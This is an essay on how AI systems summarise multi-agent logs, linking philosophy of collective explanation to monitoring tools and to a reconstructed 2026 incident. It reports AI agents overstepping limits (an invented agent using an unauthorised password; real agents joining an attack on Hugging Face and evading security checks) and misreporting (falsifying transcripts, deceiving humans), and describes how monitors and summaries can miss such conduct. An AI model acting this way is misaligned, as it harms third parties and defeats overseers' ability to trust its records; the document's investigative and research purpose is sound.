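# AI summaries of multi-agent logs and the case for collective-level explanation

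## What are agent logs, and why might they make talk of the group unnecessary?

AI summaries of multi-agent logs are short accounts, written by one or more AI systems, of what many other AI systems did while working together. Companies and safety researchers use them because the full record is usually too long for a person to read. The practice is relevant to a dispute in the philosophy of social science that is more than a century old. People explain what firms, armies and governments do by saying what those groups wanted, and philosophers disagree about whether such explanations add anything to a complete account of the members. Nobody has ever had a complete account for a group of people, but for a group of AI agents, something close to one often exists as a file.

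### What the record contains

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and sending messages. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web browser, a command line or a program that opens files. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes the work as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the result and starts again. Under this framework, a system without that loop is not an agent.

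A transcript records one agent's run. It contains the agent's instructions, messages, tool calls and their results, and, where the developer keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote out. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, single out this written reasoning as especially important because signs of intent often appear there before any action does. The log of a multi-agent system consists of every agent's transcript and the messages the agents exchanged. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, use "log" more broadly for any record that an AI system generates, including timestamps and error codes.

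In an invented example, a manager asks three agents, A, B and C, for a table of last year's sales by region. A takes the lead, asking B for the regional figures and C for the layout of the previous year's table. B finds that the sales database requires a password and tells the other two that it cannot get in. While searching old files for the layout, C finds a password in a set-up note. Nobody has given any of the agents permission to use it, but C tries it on the database, finds that it works and sends it to the others. B logs in and copies the figures, and A builds the table and reports the job finished.

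The log of this episode would run to a few pages, which anyone could read in ten minutes. B's written reasoning might include the line "need figures, access refused, ask the others", and C's might include "B is stuck, this may help". A's might contain only "figures received, build table".

### The case against talking about the group

Methodological individualism is the view that we should explain social events by the actions, beliefs and aims of individuals. The sociologist Max Weber set it out in *Economy and Society* (1922). Weber accepted everyday talk of states making plans or companies suffering losses, but he held that sociologists must treat such bodies as "solely the resultants and modes of organization" of what particular people do (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*). He thought that we understand an action when we grasp the motive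 behind it, and that only individuals have motives, so we cannot understand a social event through an explanation that never reaches individuals.

The individualist need not say that any individual intended the outcome. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of how a path forms through a wood. Each walker takes the easiest way through and, by trampling it a little, makes it easier for the next. In time there is a path, though nobody planned one. One can tell the sales story the same way. A's goal was to get a table, B's was to get figures, and C's was to help B, and together they got into a locked database.

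In the 1950s the philosopher J.W.N. Watkins distinguished "rock-bottom" explanations, which are given in terms of individuals, from "half-way" ones, which explain one large-scale fact by another, as when an economist relates inflation to unemployment. Watkins granted that a half-way explanation need not be false or meaningless. Given that concession, the sociologist Lars Udehn could object that being able to explain something through individuals does not mean one should. His objection is strongest when half-way knowledge is enough for the purpose at hand.

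Analytical sociologists, a more recent school, require less than Weber did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, they accept a group-level explanation if someone also supplies the mechanism underneath it. Usually, a social situation gives individuals certain beliefs, desires and opportunities, they act on these, and their actions add up to a new social situation. In the sales example, B's message that the database was locked gave C a reason to care about a password it would otherwise have ignored. C tried the password and shared it, and from then on all three had access.

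Anyone who wanted explanations of this kind for human groups ran into a shortage of evidence. Finding out what each of several hundred people did and thought is slow and expensive, and the philosopher Todd Jones has offered that expense as a reason for sometimes preferring group-level explanations. A log seems to abolish the expense. The evidence about individuals is already there, including something that looks like a statement of each one's motives. Hence the argument that logs appear to hand the individualist:

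1. Whatever the group did, it did through its members' messages and actions.
2. The log contains all of those messages and actions.
3. So the contents of the log fix every fact about what the group did.
4. So an account of the group adds nothing to the log.

Most present-day defenders of group-level explanation would accept something like step 3 for human groups. They agree that social facts depend on facts about individuals (and sometimes about material objects), in the sense that the social facts could not differ unless those other facts differed too. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. But these defenders reject the move to step 4, because a list of what every member did may settle what happened without being the best explanation of it or explaining everything one wanted to know.

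Step 2 is also less secure than it looks, at least for motives. Weber's case for individuals rested on access to their motives, and a log is only a fallible guide to C's, even though it lists everything C sent and ran. Reid and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it acts on, though they still rate such reasoning among the best evidence available.

### Almost nobody reads the log

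The argument also assumes that someone reads through the record, which is reasonable for three agents and one table but not for working systems. AI developers measure text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. A single long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), and Kirgis and colleagues describe runs of thousands of actions and millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, one agent's transcript of two million tokens would take about a hundred hours to read.

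Dubois and colleagues therefore call it impractical to read every transcript in a large collection. They advise researchers to read a sample, and in some cases only the beginning and the end. Developers do not routinely do even this much when they test agents. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to cost and to evaluators facing too little accountability for skipping the work.

Having many agents adds a difficulty beyond the length of the logs. The deliberation behind a decision may be spread across several agents, so someone has to piece it together. As Reid and colleagues observe, no single record then contains the whole chain of reasoning, even when each step is legible. In the sales example, B's transcript does not explain where the password came from, and the only sign in A's transcript that the database had been off limits is a message from B. *DiLLS* (2026), which presents a tool for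 diagnosing faults in multi-agent systems, reports that the experts its designers consulted often needed information that was not explicit in either the logs or the models' outputs.

Increasingly, AI systems read and summarize the logs. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of work on language models and software logs, describes summaries as common where reading the raw record is impractical, and identifies the models' main contribution as turning noisy streams of entries into "coherent narratives". Such narratives can easily treat the group as the main actor. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed an incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they describe what the "board" achieved and the risks that agents ran for the "collective". Most people therefore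 learn what the logs contain through accounts that talk about the group, even though the logs were supposed to make such talk unnecessary.

### Counts, structures and aims

Some statements about a group are just counts of its members. "Most of the agents tried to open the database" is true because B and C tried and A did not, and a reader can check it by going through the transcripts one at a time. Researchers who analyse logs make such statements all the time. Dubois and colleagues give the example of asking whether agents with longer written reasoning succeed more often.

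"A assigned work to B and C" is a statement about structure. It describes a relation between the agents, and the evidence for it is in the messages they exchanged. Statements about structure can also cover much more of the group, such as that one agent handed out a tenth of all the work, or that two halves of the group never communicated. These still only describe how the agents were arranged, so they can be true even if the group has no goals of its own.

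"The system was trying to get into the sales database" is different because it ascribes an aim to the group. In the example, no agent sets that aim for the three of them. A never tries the database, B asks for help with a refused login, and C offers a password it happened to find. The sentence may just be a loose way of saying that B and C each tried to get in, which is a count of individual agents that the log supports. Or it may mean that the three were pursuing access together and would have kept trying by other means if C had found no password. This second reading is a much stronger claim, and it is the only one that treats the group as an agent. The few pages of log do not obviously support it.

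The distinction matters because the philosophical literature tends to put all of these in one category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of what defenders of group-level explanation count as social phenomena includes a literacy rate, the density of a network, and a government's desire to stay in power. Individualists dispute several items on the list, which is one reason the two sides often end up arguing about different things. Someone could therefore prove that the social sciences need unemployment rates and still leave open whether groups have desires.

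### Needing the description, and believing in the group

A group agent is a group that has and acts on aims of its own, over and above those of its members. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) sets out the main positions. The philosopher Christian List holds that any agent must have states representing how things are, states representing how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. He and Philip Pettit have argued that some organised groups literally meet these conditions. Peter French had earlier located the agency of corporations in their internal decision structure, which consists of the chart of offices and the rules that turn many people's views into one corporate decision. A, B and C have very little such structure, because although one of them hands out work, no rule combines their three views into one.

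Manuel Velasquez objected to French that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. On this view, people have real intentions because they have conscious minds, whereas a group has intentions only "as if", either by analogy or because the law treats it that way. This objection is harder to make when the members are AI agents. Reid and colleagues say that an agent "plans" when it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them, and they say they don't mean to imply human-like intent. If C's wish to help B is also only "as if", we can't favour C over the group on the grounds that only individuals have real intentions. Weber's reason for stopping at individuals has the same problem. An individualist about AI agents may need another reason, such as that each agent has a transcript, while the group has no mind or memory apart from what its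 members write and read.

Whether group agents exist is a separate question from whether anyone needs to talk as though they do. A collective-level description is a statement whose subject is the group and not its members. It is indispensable in practice if readers with limited time and memory need it to understand or act in time. It is indispensable in principle if even a reader with unlimited time and memory would miss something true without it. Jones argues that group-level explanations take less work than explanations through individuals and can be easier to teach. This supports only need in practice, because Jones assumes that an explanation through individuals is also available.

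Neither sort of need would show that a group agent exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is common to hold that the social sciences require group-level explanations while denying that social phenomena exist in their own right. An economist, for example, may need the inflation rate without believing that the economy is an agent. A group agent could also exist without being needed in an explanation. If A, B and C did somehow form one, an investigator who only wanted to know where the password came from could ignore the group and look at what C opened.

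Human readers' dependence on AI summaries of agent logs therefore raises at least two questions. The first is whether that dependence shows collective-level explanation to be indispensable, and if so, whether in practice or in principle. The second is whether the summaries are faithful. A summary is faithful if the log supports every claim in it and its omissions do not mislead on the question someone asked. "The agents worked together to break into the database" makes a better story than an account of what A, B and C did, and the summariser may have added the claim of cooperation without support from the log.

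The last is accountability. Reid and colleagues separate finding which agent caused an outcome from finding who authorised it to act. They allow that sometimes no single step was decisive, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. The manager with the sales table may have to decide between the employee who left a password in a set-up note, the team that gave C access to old files, and whoever put A in charge without telling it what was off limits. Being told that the system was trying to get into the database does not help the manager decide.

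## How do the tools turn millions of words into a short account?

Most tools for condensing agent logs work in layers. An AI model summarizes each transcript separately. Then a model, sometimes a more capable one, reads those summaries together and writes a shorter summary of them all. A large log may go through several layers before a person reads anything. Someone chooses a question for each layer, often in a line or two of instructions to the model, and the model tends to leave out whatever isn't relevant to that question.

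### Summaries of summaries

The layers come from systems that monitored people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one in *Clio* (2024). Clio lets the company study how people use its chatbot while protecting their privacy. A model extracts a few "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user wanted done. Software converts these descriptions into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, then uses the numbers to group the conversations. Models label the groups and arrange them in a hierarchy, so a reader can start at "Writing assistance" and work down to people who wanted help with a dark comedy.

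To protect privacy, Clio also removes small groups of chats, for example those with fewer than 50, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from the system. This makes sense for learning what people commonly do, but in an incident investigation it could remove the only relevant conversation.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes another Anthropic system, which looks for misuse of a version of Claude that can operate a computer. Ordinary monitors score each interaction for harm separately, so they miss things like click farms, which defraud advertisers through huge numbers of clicks that each look like someone testing a website. In the Anthropic system, a model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. A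 model then reads hundreds of these summaries together and reports on the overall pattern, citing representative interactions so that staff can check them.

Staff compared the lower-layer summaries with the originals and rated 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for judging harm. They found the upper layer harder to check because it contains more abstract inferences. Reviewers read the report first, and if they agreed that it pointed to a violation, they looked at the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. This procedure catches false alarms but is much less effective at catching reports that wrongly describe someone's activity as harmless.

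The lower layer's instructions were to describe the user's intent, and the reports usually covered a single user. This was reasonable, since a user is normally a person who wants something. Researchers have since used the same layers on transcripts with no single person behind them. A model that summarises the work of hundreds of agents may still have instructions to describe their goal, but it is no longer obvious who "they" are, or whether they shared one.

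### What the reading model gets to see

Docent, made by the research lab Transluce, is a tool for analysing agents' transcripts. Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with Meridian Labs, is another. It can process thousands of transcripts in parallel, according to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. Such tools are often useful for finding mundane problems. When Transluce released Docent, it reported that the tool had found software packages missing from InterCode, a test environment. Adding them raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 68.6% to 78%.

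The first step is to collect transcripts in a database. Some information is already missing at this point, before anyone decides what to leave out, and later steps can't recover it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that existing logs commonly record inputs, outputs and the circumstances of a run, but less consistently record the agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed its actions. In the sales example, the log might show that C logged in with a password but not whether C was allowed to.

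Analysts then remove more material. Dubois and colleagues, who set out a seven-step procedure with examples in Inspect Scout, describe filtering out incomplete runs and personal information at this stage. In their example, a test of how well agents solve hacking challenges, they kept only completed runs and ended up with 1,247 transcripts. Excluding incomplete runs makes sense when measuring skill, but after an incident it could discard the run that somebody stopped because they noticed what was happening.

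The next step is to cut the transcripts into parts, because models can only read so much at once and tend to overlook things in the middle of a long text. Dubois and colleagues suggest cutting by time, such as taking the messages around an error, or by type, such as taking only the tool calls. Cutting makes some behaviour harder to find. A failed command is visible in a single message, but a scanner can find an inconsistency between an agent's early plan and its later actions only if it reads both.

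Docent's users can likewise show the model a slice of each transcript, such as the last five messages. Transluce's *Reading Steps* explains that the model sees the full messages by default but none of the metadata, which is information attached to a run, such as its score. If a developer has stored message times as metadata, the model will not see them unless someone changes the setting. Those times could matter a great deal if the question is whether C sent the password before or after B asked for help. Users can also choose which agents' transcripts to include from a run with several agents. In the sales example, someone who picked only the lead agent would get only the transcript of A, who never touched the database.

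### Who writes the question

Once the parts of the transcripts are ready, a classifier sweep runs a model over each one to mark where a specified behaviour occurs. Dubois and colleagues call the program that does this a scanner, a term that also covers simple text searches.

Their hacking example shows how researchers develop a question. The agents had done worse than expected, so the researchers read some low-scoring runs and saw agents declining steps as "too dangerous". They searched all the transcripts for words like "dangerous" and "sorry", but this missed refusals phrased in other ways. They then defined four categories, ranging from an earnest attempt to persistent refusal, and had a model assign each transcript to one. The model read entire transcripts because an agent can refuse at first and comply later.

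The model's labels matched the researchers' own 99% of the time. But while checking them, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable. They widened the definition of "indirect refusal" to include these agents and ran the scanner again. This choice is debatable because an agent that honestly believes a challenge is impossible now counts as refusing it. The researchers documented the change, but someone who saw only the final count of refusals wouldn't know that it depended on the wider definition.

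A sweep for refusals also won't find, say, password sharing. Dubois and colleagues recommend giving the model an "other" category so that it can flag cases nobody thought of. They also recommend making it quote the passage behind each label, because scanners sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. The later layers can then work from these quotes, though the quotes were chosen to answer a question someone already had.

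With Docent, the person asking does not usually write the instructions. They type a question in ordinary language, and a coding agent turns it into a program that says which transcripts to read and what to ask about each. Users can read this program and, depending on their settings, approve each step before it runs. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives a complete example:

1. A database query selects 100 transcripts.
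2. A small model reads each one and writes one or two sentences about any mistakes the agent made.
3. A second query collects the 100 summaries.
4. A larger model sorts them into five to ten categories.

Step 2 might reduce a transcript of 200,000 tokens to 40 words. Those words leave out anything the agent did right, because the instructions covered only mistakes. The larger model never receives a transcript. It also has to produce between five and ten categories, a range that someone chose before knowing how many kinds of mistake there were. If there were only two kinds, the model will have to split them, and if there were thirty, it will have to merge them or leave some out.

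Users can repeat the sorting within each category to get more specific results. The Docent Agent, which plans and runs whole investigations, then writes a report. In one of Transluce's sample requests, the user asks for failures that are "actionable" and "prevalent", meaning that a developer could fix them and they are common. Developers want to know about such failures, but this request would tend to leave out a single agent sharing a single password, because that is not common.

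Transluce says that the report cites every run behind each claim. It also warns that a step can cite only what it directly receives. In the example with 100 transcripts, the larger model can therefore cite the summaries but not the transcripts. A reader who doubts one of its categories has to trace it to a summary and then to the transcript. The program records these links, so the check is possible, but it takes work.

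### Ninety million tokens of Diplomacy

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give figures for every layer and tested the final output. They studied agents playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory by negotiating, forming alliances and sometimes betraying each other. They trained a model to play by rewarding it for doing well, and wanted to know how its play changed during training.

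Each transcript, or trajectory, records the trained agent's part in one game, including its written thoughts, messages and diary. The two training runs each had 25 batches of 128 games. The summarising process began with 36 games from each batch, leaving out nearly three quarters of them. The remaining steps, modelled on the process Sumers and colleagues had described, were as follows.

| Layer | What the model read | What it wrote |
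|---|---|---|
| One game | about 50,000 tokens | about 10,000 tokens |
| One batch | 36 game summaries, about 360,000 tokens | about 10,000 tokens |
| All batches | 50 batch summaries, about 500,000 tokens | 14 hypotheses |

The 36 games in a batch total about 1.8 million tokens, which the model shortens by a factor of about 180. If it gave each game equal space, each would get about 200 words. Before that shortening, all 50 batches together total about 90 million tokens, or nearly 70 million words.

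The model had to write a timeline of each game and copy out the exact text of every diary entry and every message sent. For each batch of games, it had to look for patterns, including "shared strategies", "consistent mistakes" and new behaviours, and say what separated the best games from the worst. A different model then read the batch summaries and proposed hypotheses about how the agent's behaviour changed, including that the agent increasingly used offers of peace to hide an imminent attack.

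Three developers who had worked on the game environment rated these hypotheses without knowing where they came from. The hypotheses averaged 0.90 out of 1 for helpfulness, the highest score of the three methods in the study.

The researchers then tested whether the hypotheses helped AI judges tell early play from late play. The judges saw two 250-token passages, one from early in training and one from late, and had to say which was which, with and without a hypothesis. Only 3 of the 14 hypotheses led to a statistically significant improvement, compared with 26 of 29 from a rival method. That method used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that each respond to a particular kind of text. The researchers grouped related features and described what each group picked up. This revealed, for example, that the agent increasingly styled itself as Napoleon,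 a pattern largely absent from the summaries.

In a similar test, 32 human volunteers gave 277 answers. One of the six summariser hypotheses they tried, that the agent increasingly targeted Germany, raised their accuracy by 41 percentage points. The other five lowered it by 15 to 48 points. Five of the 12 feature descriptions also made people less accurate.

These tests are somewhat unfair to the summaries. As Yan and colleagues suggest, a growing appetite for risk shows over a whole game and may be invisible in 200 words. The human test also used only five pairs of passages for each hypothesis, so the individual figures are rough. The hypotheses may still be true, but the results show that experts can find a summary helpful even when it does not help people recognise the behaviour in the log. This is a concern for anyone who judges summaries by how illuminating they seem.

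One of the hypotheses that made volunteers less accurate closely resembled a sample answer in the model's instructions. The hypothesis, "Increasing Diplomatic Aggression", described a defiant tone that included "issuing ultimatums and rejecting demands". The sample, "Increasing Aggression", also described a defiant tone and used the same five words. The model may have copied the sample. Or the researchers may have taken the sample from an earlier output, in which case the resemblance doesn't count against the hypothesis. Still, an example meant to show the format could end up as a finding if the model copies it.

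### How the group becomes the subject

The Diplomacy hypotheses describe a trained agent's behaviour across many separate games. "Agents increasingly attack Germany" is a rough count, and it can't be a claim about a collective aim because the agents in different games never communicated. But the instruction to find "shared strategies" would work just as well on a log of agents that did communicate. A strategy could be called "shared" because a hundred agents each arrived at it independently or because they agreed on it. A summary that uses the word without explanation doesn't give the next model enough information to tell which is meant.

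The sales example is small enough to follow a group subject through the layers. Suppose that a model summarises each transcript accurately:

- A assigned the work, received the figures and built the table.
- B could not log in, told the others, and later used a password from C.
- C found a password in an old file, tried it and shared it.

Another model now merges the three summaries into one sentence. If it is instructed to describe what happened, it may write that "the agents found a password and used it to get into the sales database". This is roughly true, but it implies that A took part, just because A is one of "the agents". If the model is instructed to describe the agents' strategy, it has to supply one, and it may write that "the agents worked together to get round the login", although none of the three summaries includes such a plan.

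Suppose there were fifty teams like this one, and the next model sorts their summaries into categories. It might put this team under "coordinated circumvention of access controls", along with teams that did openly plan a break-in. The category's name has to cover all its members, but it will probably fit the most striking cases best. The model that writes the final report is given the category and its size, and writes that "the system repeatedly sought access to restricted data". That sentence treats many agents as a single system with a goal. The model can't detect that A never tried the database, because it wasn't given A's transcript.

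Each model made a small change that its instructions allowed or even required, and none had to invent an event. The lack of space also encouraged these changes. A 1,000-word report on an incident with 1,200 agents has less than one word per agent, so it cannot describe each of them, but it could still give counts. "Two of the three agents logged in with a password that one of them had found" is hardly longer than the sentence about working together, and the log supports all of it. But a model asked to describe a strategy will not reliably give the count.

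### Asking only for actions

*DiLLS*, a fault-finding tool for multi-agent systems, was designed to produce summaries that go beyond what the agents wrote. One of its stated design goals is to "elicit hidden thoughts of agent behaviors". The summaries were also meant to have several levels of detail, so that developers could move between an overview and particular actions. A plausible guess about an agent's reasoning can give a developer a good place to start looking for a fault, and a wrong guess does little harm if the developer goes on to check it.

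In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, by contrast, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise the work of software-repair agents under four headings: the goal of the task, the material the agent explored, the edits it made, and an overview of its path. They gave the model the task description, a list of the agent's actions, the agent's final repair and a reference repair. They told it to describe observable actions and edits, and not to infer whether the repair was correct or what unobserved reasoning lay behind it.

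The goal in these summaries comes from the task description. When the researchers compared the wording of each part with the original description of the fault, the part about the goal matched most closely. The model could fill in this part without attributing any motive to the agent beyond its assigned job.

The summaries were still useful without the motives. Duan and colleagues used them to estimate how well an agent would do on a full set of tasks from its results on a tenth of them. Their estimates were off by an average of 4.1 percentage points across four sets of tasks. When they stopped using the summaries to choose which tasks to try, the error rose to 5.4 points.

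But it is much easier to predict scores without knowing motives than to investigate an incident without knowing them. In the sales example, C had written "B is stuck, this may help", which is the best evidence of why C tried the password. A model given only a list of actions might not receive this line. An investigator could instead ask for the actions and exact quotations of any reasons the agents wrote down, each under the name of the agent who wrote it. This would keep C's reason without attributing it to all three agents.

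### Condensing a log without telling a story

A summary need not be prose. A provenance graph is a diagram of which results went into which later actions, and Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, present a prototype that builds such graphs from ordinary logs. Every tool call gets a point in the diagram, and so does every file, value or other result. The program then looks for identifying strings, such as a filename or web address, that appear in the result of one call and again in the input to a later one. In the paper's notation, it links a result $e_j$ to a later call $a_i$ if

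$$K(e_j) \cap \operatorname{refs}(c_i.\text{args}) \neq \emptyset, \quad j < i,$$

where $K(e_j)$ is the set of strings that identify the result and $\operatorname{refs}(c_i.\text{args})$ is the set of things that the later call's input refers to. In other words, the two sets must have at least one member in common, and the result must come first.

Many connections are less clear, such as when an agent reuses a number or a term without naming the file it came from. AgentTrails stores these as candidates and lets a language model propose corrections to the graph. It keeps exact matches, candidates and the model's corrections distinct, so readers can see which links are guesses more easily than they usually can in a prose summary.

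The program can also merge the graphs of several runs. It groups tool calls that play similar roles and counts how many runs contain each call and each link. Prose summaries of several runs tend to replace such counts with a plural subject, such as "the agents". *Transect* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that work through shared files. Across 131 agent sessions, it matches each file an agent read to whoever had written it.

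A graph of the sales example would run from the set-up note to the password, then to C's and B's logins, and from B's login to the figures and A's table. It would show that the table depended on a password that A never saw, which is hard to learn from A's transcript. The graph would not attribute aims to anyone, so it would not show that C was trying to help B. It would show that the login was unauthorised only if the log recorded permissions.

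Wu and colleagues have not yet assessed the system on the very long transcripts or large collections that most need condensing. They have marked the correct links by hand in 10 transcripts, 234 links in all, and describe their results so far as preliminary. A graph with many thousands of points would be about as hard to read as the log, so AgentTrails includes an AI assistant that describes the selected part of the graph in prose. The assistant's instructions can lead it to describe what the agents were trying to do, as any other summariser's can.

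## How was an incident involving 1,200 agents reconstructed?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills by giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. About 1,200 of these agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files while trying to defeat the test's automated scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators think the agents did this mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

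OpenAI says in its technical report that it first found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. The company has since reviewed millions of training and test runs for misbehaviour. It also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done and why. OpenAI's report and the outside groups' report both came out on 26 August. OpenAI's is 37 pages long, and the outside report, which concentrates on how the agents worked together, is 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

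### A record that takes 130,000 hours to read

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers but worked mainly from two sources. One was a copy of the agents' message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most entries are fragments because agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. Wijk and colleagues identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. They decoded 4,489 of the files but opened or ran far fewer.

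The other source was about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had found most of them by searching for runs in which the agent used the board, so the set leaves out the many thousands of agents that never came across it. This affects how to read the percentages. For instance, over 90% of one group of 533 agents joined the attack, but all 533 had been on the board for at least four hours before it began.

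OpenAI withheld exact figures for the transcripts' length, so an estimate of the reading time needs an assumption. Suppose that they averaged 2 million tokens each, or about 100 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. One person would need

$$1{,}300 \times 100 = 130{,}000 \text{ hours},$$

or 65 years at 2,000 working hours a year. If the average were only 500,000 tokens, it would still take 16 years.

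Three people reading twelve hours a day for six days would finish two transcripts. They could instead read about 2,500 words of every transcript, which is one word in 600. That might show them what most agents did most of the time, but they would probably miss anything that happened only once, such as one agent finding working Hugging Face credentials.

Reading only the messages would be quicker, since one person could read all 63,000 in 175 hours at ten seconds each. But they were terse and full of codes. The first consisted of a prefix, the words "HELP PHASEONE", a task number and "NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA". The agent had worked out that nothing in its target program used the output of the bug it was supposed to exploit, and it wanted suggestions. Someone could learn this from the agent's transcript but hardly from the message. Wijk and colleagues found that messages throughout the board were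 difficult to understand without the context that the agents had when they wrote and read them. That context was in the transcripts, which people didn't have time to read.

### Twelve searches of every transcript

The investigators gave most of the reading to analysis agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the incident. These agents often managed large trees of subagents. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting them process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit. At that speed, one pass through 2.6 billion tokens takes less than seven minutes. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript.

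Much of the analysis relied on twelve classifier sweeps over the full set of transcripts. For each stretch of a transcript, a model listed the entries that best showed the behaviour being looked for, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote its conclusions for the investigators.

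The investigators did not have time to read all of these conclusions. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages during the investigation, which would take one person more than 30 hours to read at 500 words a page. The investigators also often found that the agents' writing was hard to understand and that the agents were poor at picking out what mattered most.

| Behaviour the sweep targeted | What came of it |
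|---|---|
| Attacking Hugging Face | The figure of about 700 agents |
| Communicating outside the main board | Several other channels |
| Deleting or changing messages | Some attempts, no known successes |
| Hacking others on the way to Hugging Face | Investigators read the analysis quickly |
| Large joint projects | Investigators read little of the analysis |
| Team structures and coordination | Investigators read little of the analysis |
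| Helping other agents at no clear benefit to oneself | Many examples |
| Deceiving humans | Some examples |
| Evading security checks | Investigators read little of the final analysis and used examples from an earlier sweep of 285 transcripts |
| Tampering with transcripts | Many attempts, and 96 transcripts with falsified entries |
| Manipulating one's own written reasoning | No evidence of it |
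| Alerting humans | Three to six agents considered it, and none did it |

The sweeps for joint projects and for team structures, which bear most directly on what the group did, went largely unread. Wijk and colleagues still describe several joint projects at length. They reconstructed these largely by following messages between agents, and many of the examples came from the sweep for agents helping one another. The descriptions may well be accurate, but they cover the projects the investigators found in these ways, and the one search designed to find joint projects wherever they occurred contributed little.

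The tampering sweep shows how much depends on knowing what to search for. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, recalls that the team discovered on its second-to-last day that the agents had tried to manipulate their transcripts. An earlier sweep for deception had missed the falsified entries. The investigators noticed them while following up its results, and only then added a sweep for tampering. The new sweep still missed at least one agent that they knew had falsified entries.

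The estimates also depended on how interest in tampering was defined. The investigators report that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering, but some of their earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around 50%. They think the model applied the stricter definition too narrowly, so the true figure is probably above 20%.

The falsified entries also weaken the assumption that a log contains everything its agents did. About 7% of these transcripts contain entries that misreport what happened. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. They looked for subtler cases and found none, but they could not rule them out, because an agent might have falsified its record too well for them to detect.

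### Tracing messages to their authors

To check how much of the board's activity the transcripts covered, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and told an analysis agent to find the action that had posted each one. As Wijk and colleagues report, it found the exact action for 93. For another six it found a likely or certain author but not the action, in some cases because the transcript broke off too early or because a reset of the agent's computing environment had erased part of it. (Their published breakdown adds up to 101 messages, so one of its figures is probably off by one.)

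They conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 messages cannot establish this very precisely. If the search failed completely for one of them, the true share of such messages could plausibly be as high as 5%. The transcripts capture only a bit over 90% of the activity itself because many of them have gaps.

Agents signed messages with names they had chosen, and at first the investigators were unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent. Once they could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, they found that a name usually belonged to only one.

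They could then describe who did what. For example, they estimate that one agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become busier. These figures are rough because they come from comparing two ways of deciding what counts as an assignment. But they are claims about structure that someone with access to the log could check message by message.

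### Fifty-six kinds of work

The investigators also wanted to know what the agents were working on and when. A model went through the transcripts again, picked out the most important messages that each agent wrote or read, and briefly described what each message meant in context. This produced a database of about 110,000 messages, far more than the agents had posted. Wijk and colleagues think most of the excess consists of messages that agents tried and failed to post, with some duplicates.

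An analysis agent drew up a list of 56 kinds of work from the investigators' rough notes. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned each message to one kind. The investigators did this at the last minute and had no chance to check how much context Terra received with each message. They call the list "flawed but detailed".

They then grouped the 56 kinds into broader clusters that matched their own understanding of the agents' goals. They noticed that Terra was very unreliable at telling messages about tampering with transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer directly. They merged the two, which was sensible because the data could not support the distinction.

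The resulting charts show the agents' effort shifting between a few large projects over five days. They are useful evidence of how much traffic each project generated, but weaker evidence that the agents themselves divided the work this way, because the investigators based the divisions partly on their notes and partly on their view of the agents' goals.

### What people checked by hand

The investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with selected parts of many transcripts. Analysis agents picked out most of those parts. OpenAI's researchers pointed the investigators to some others, and the investigators chose some at random.

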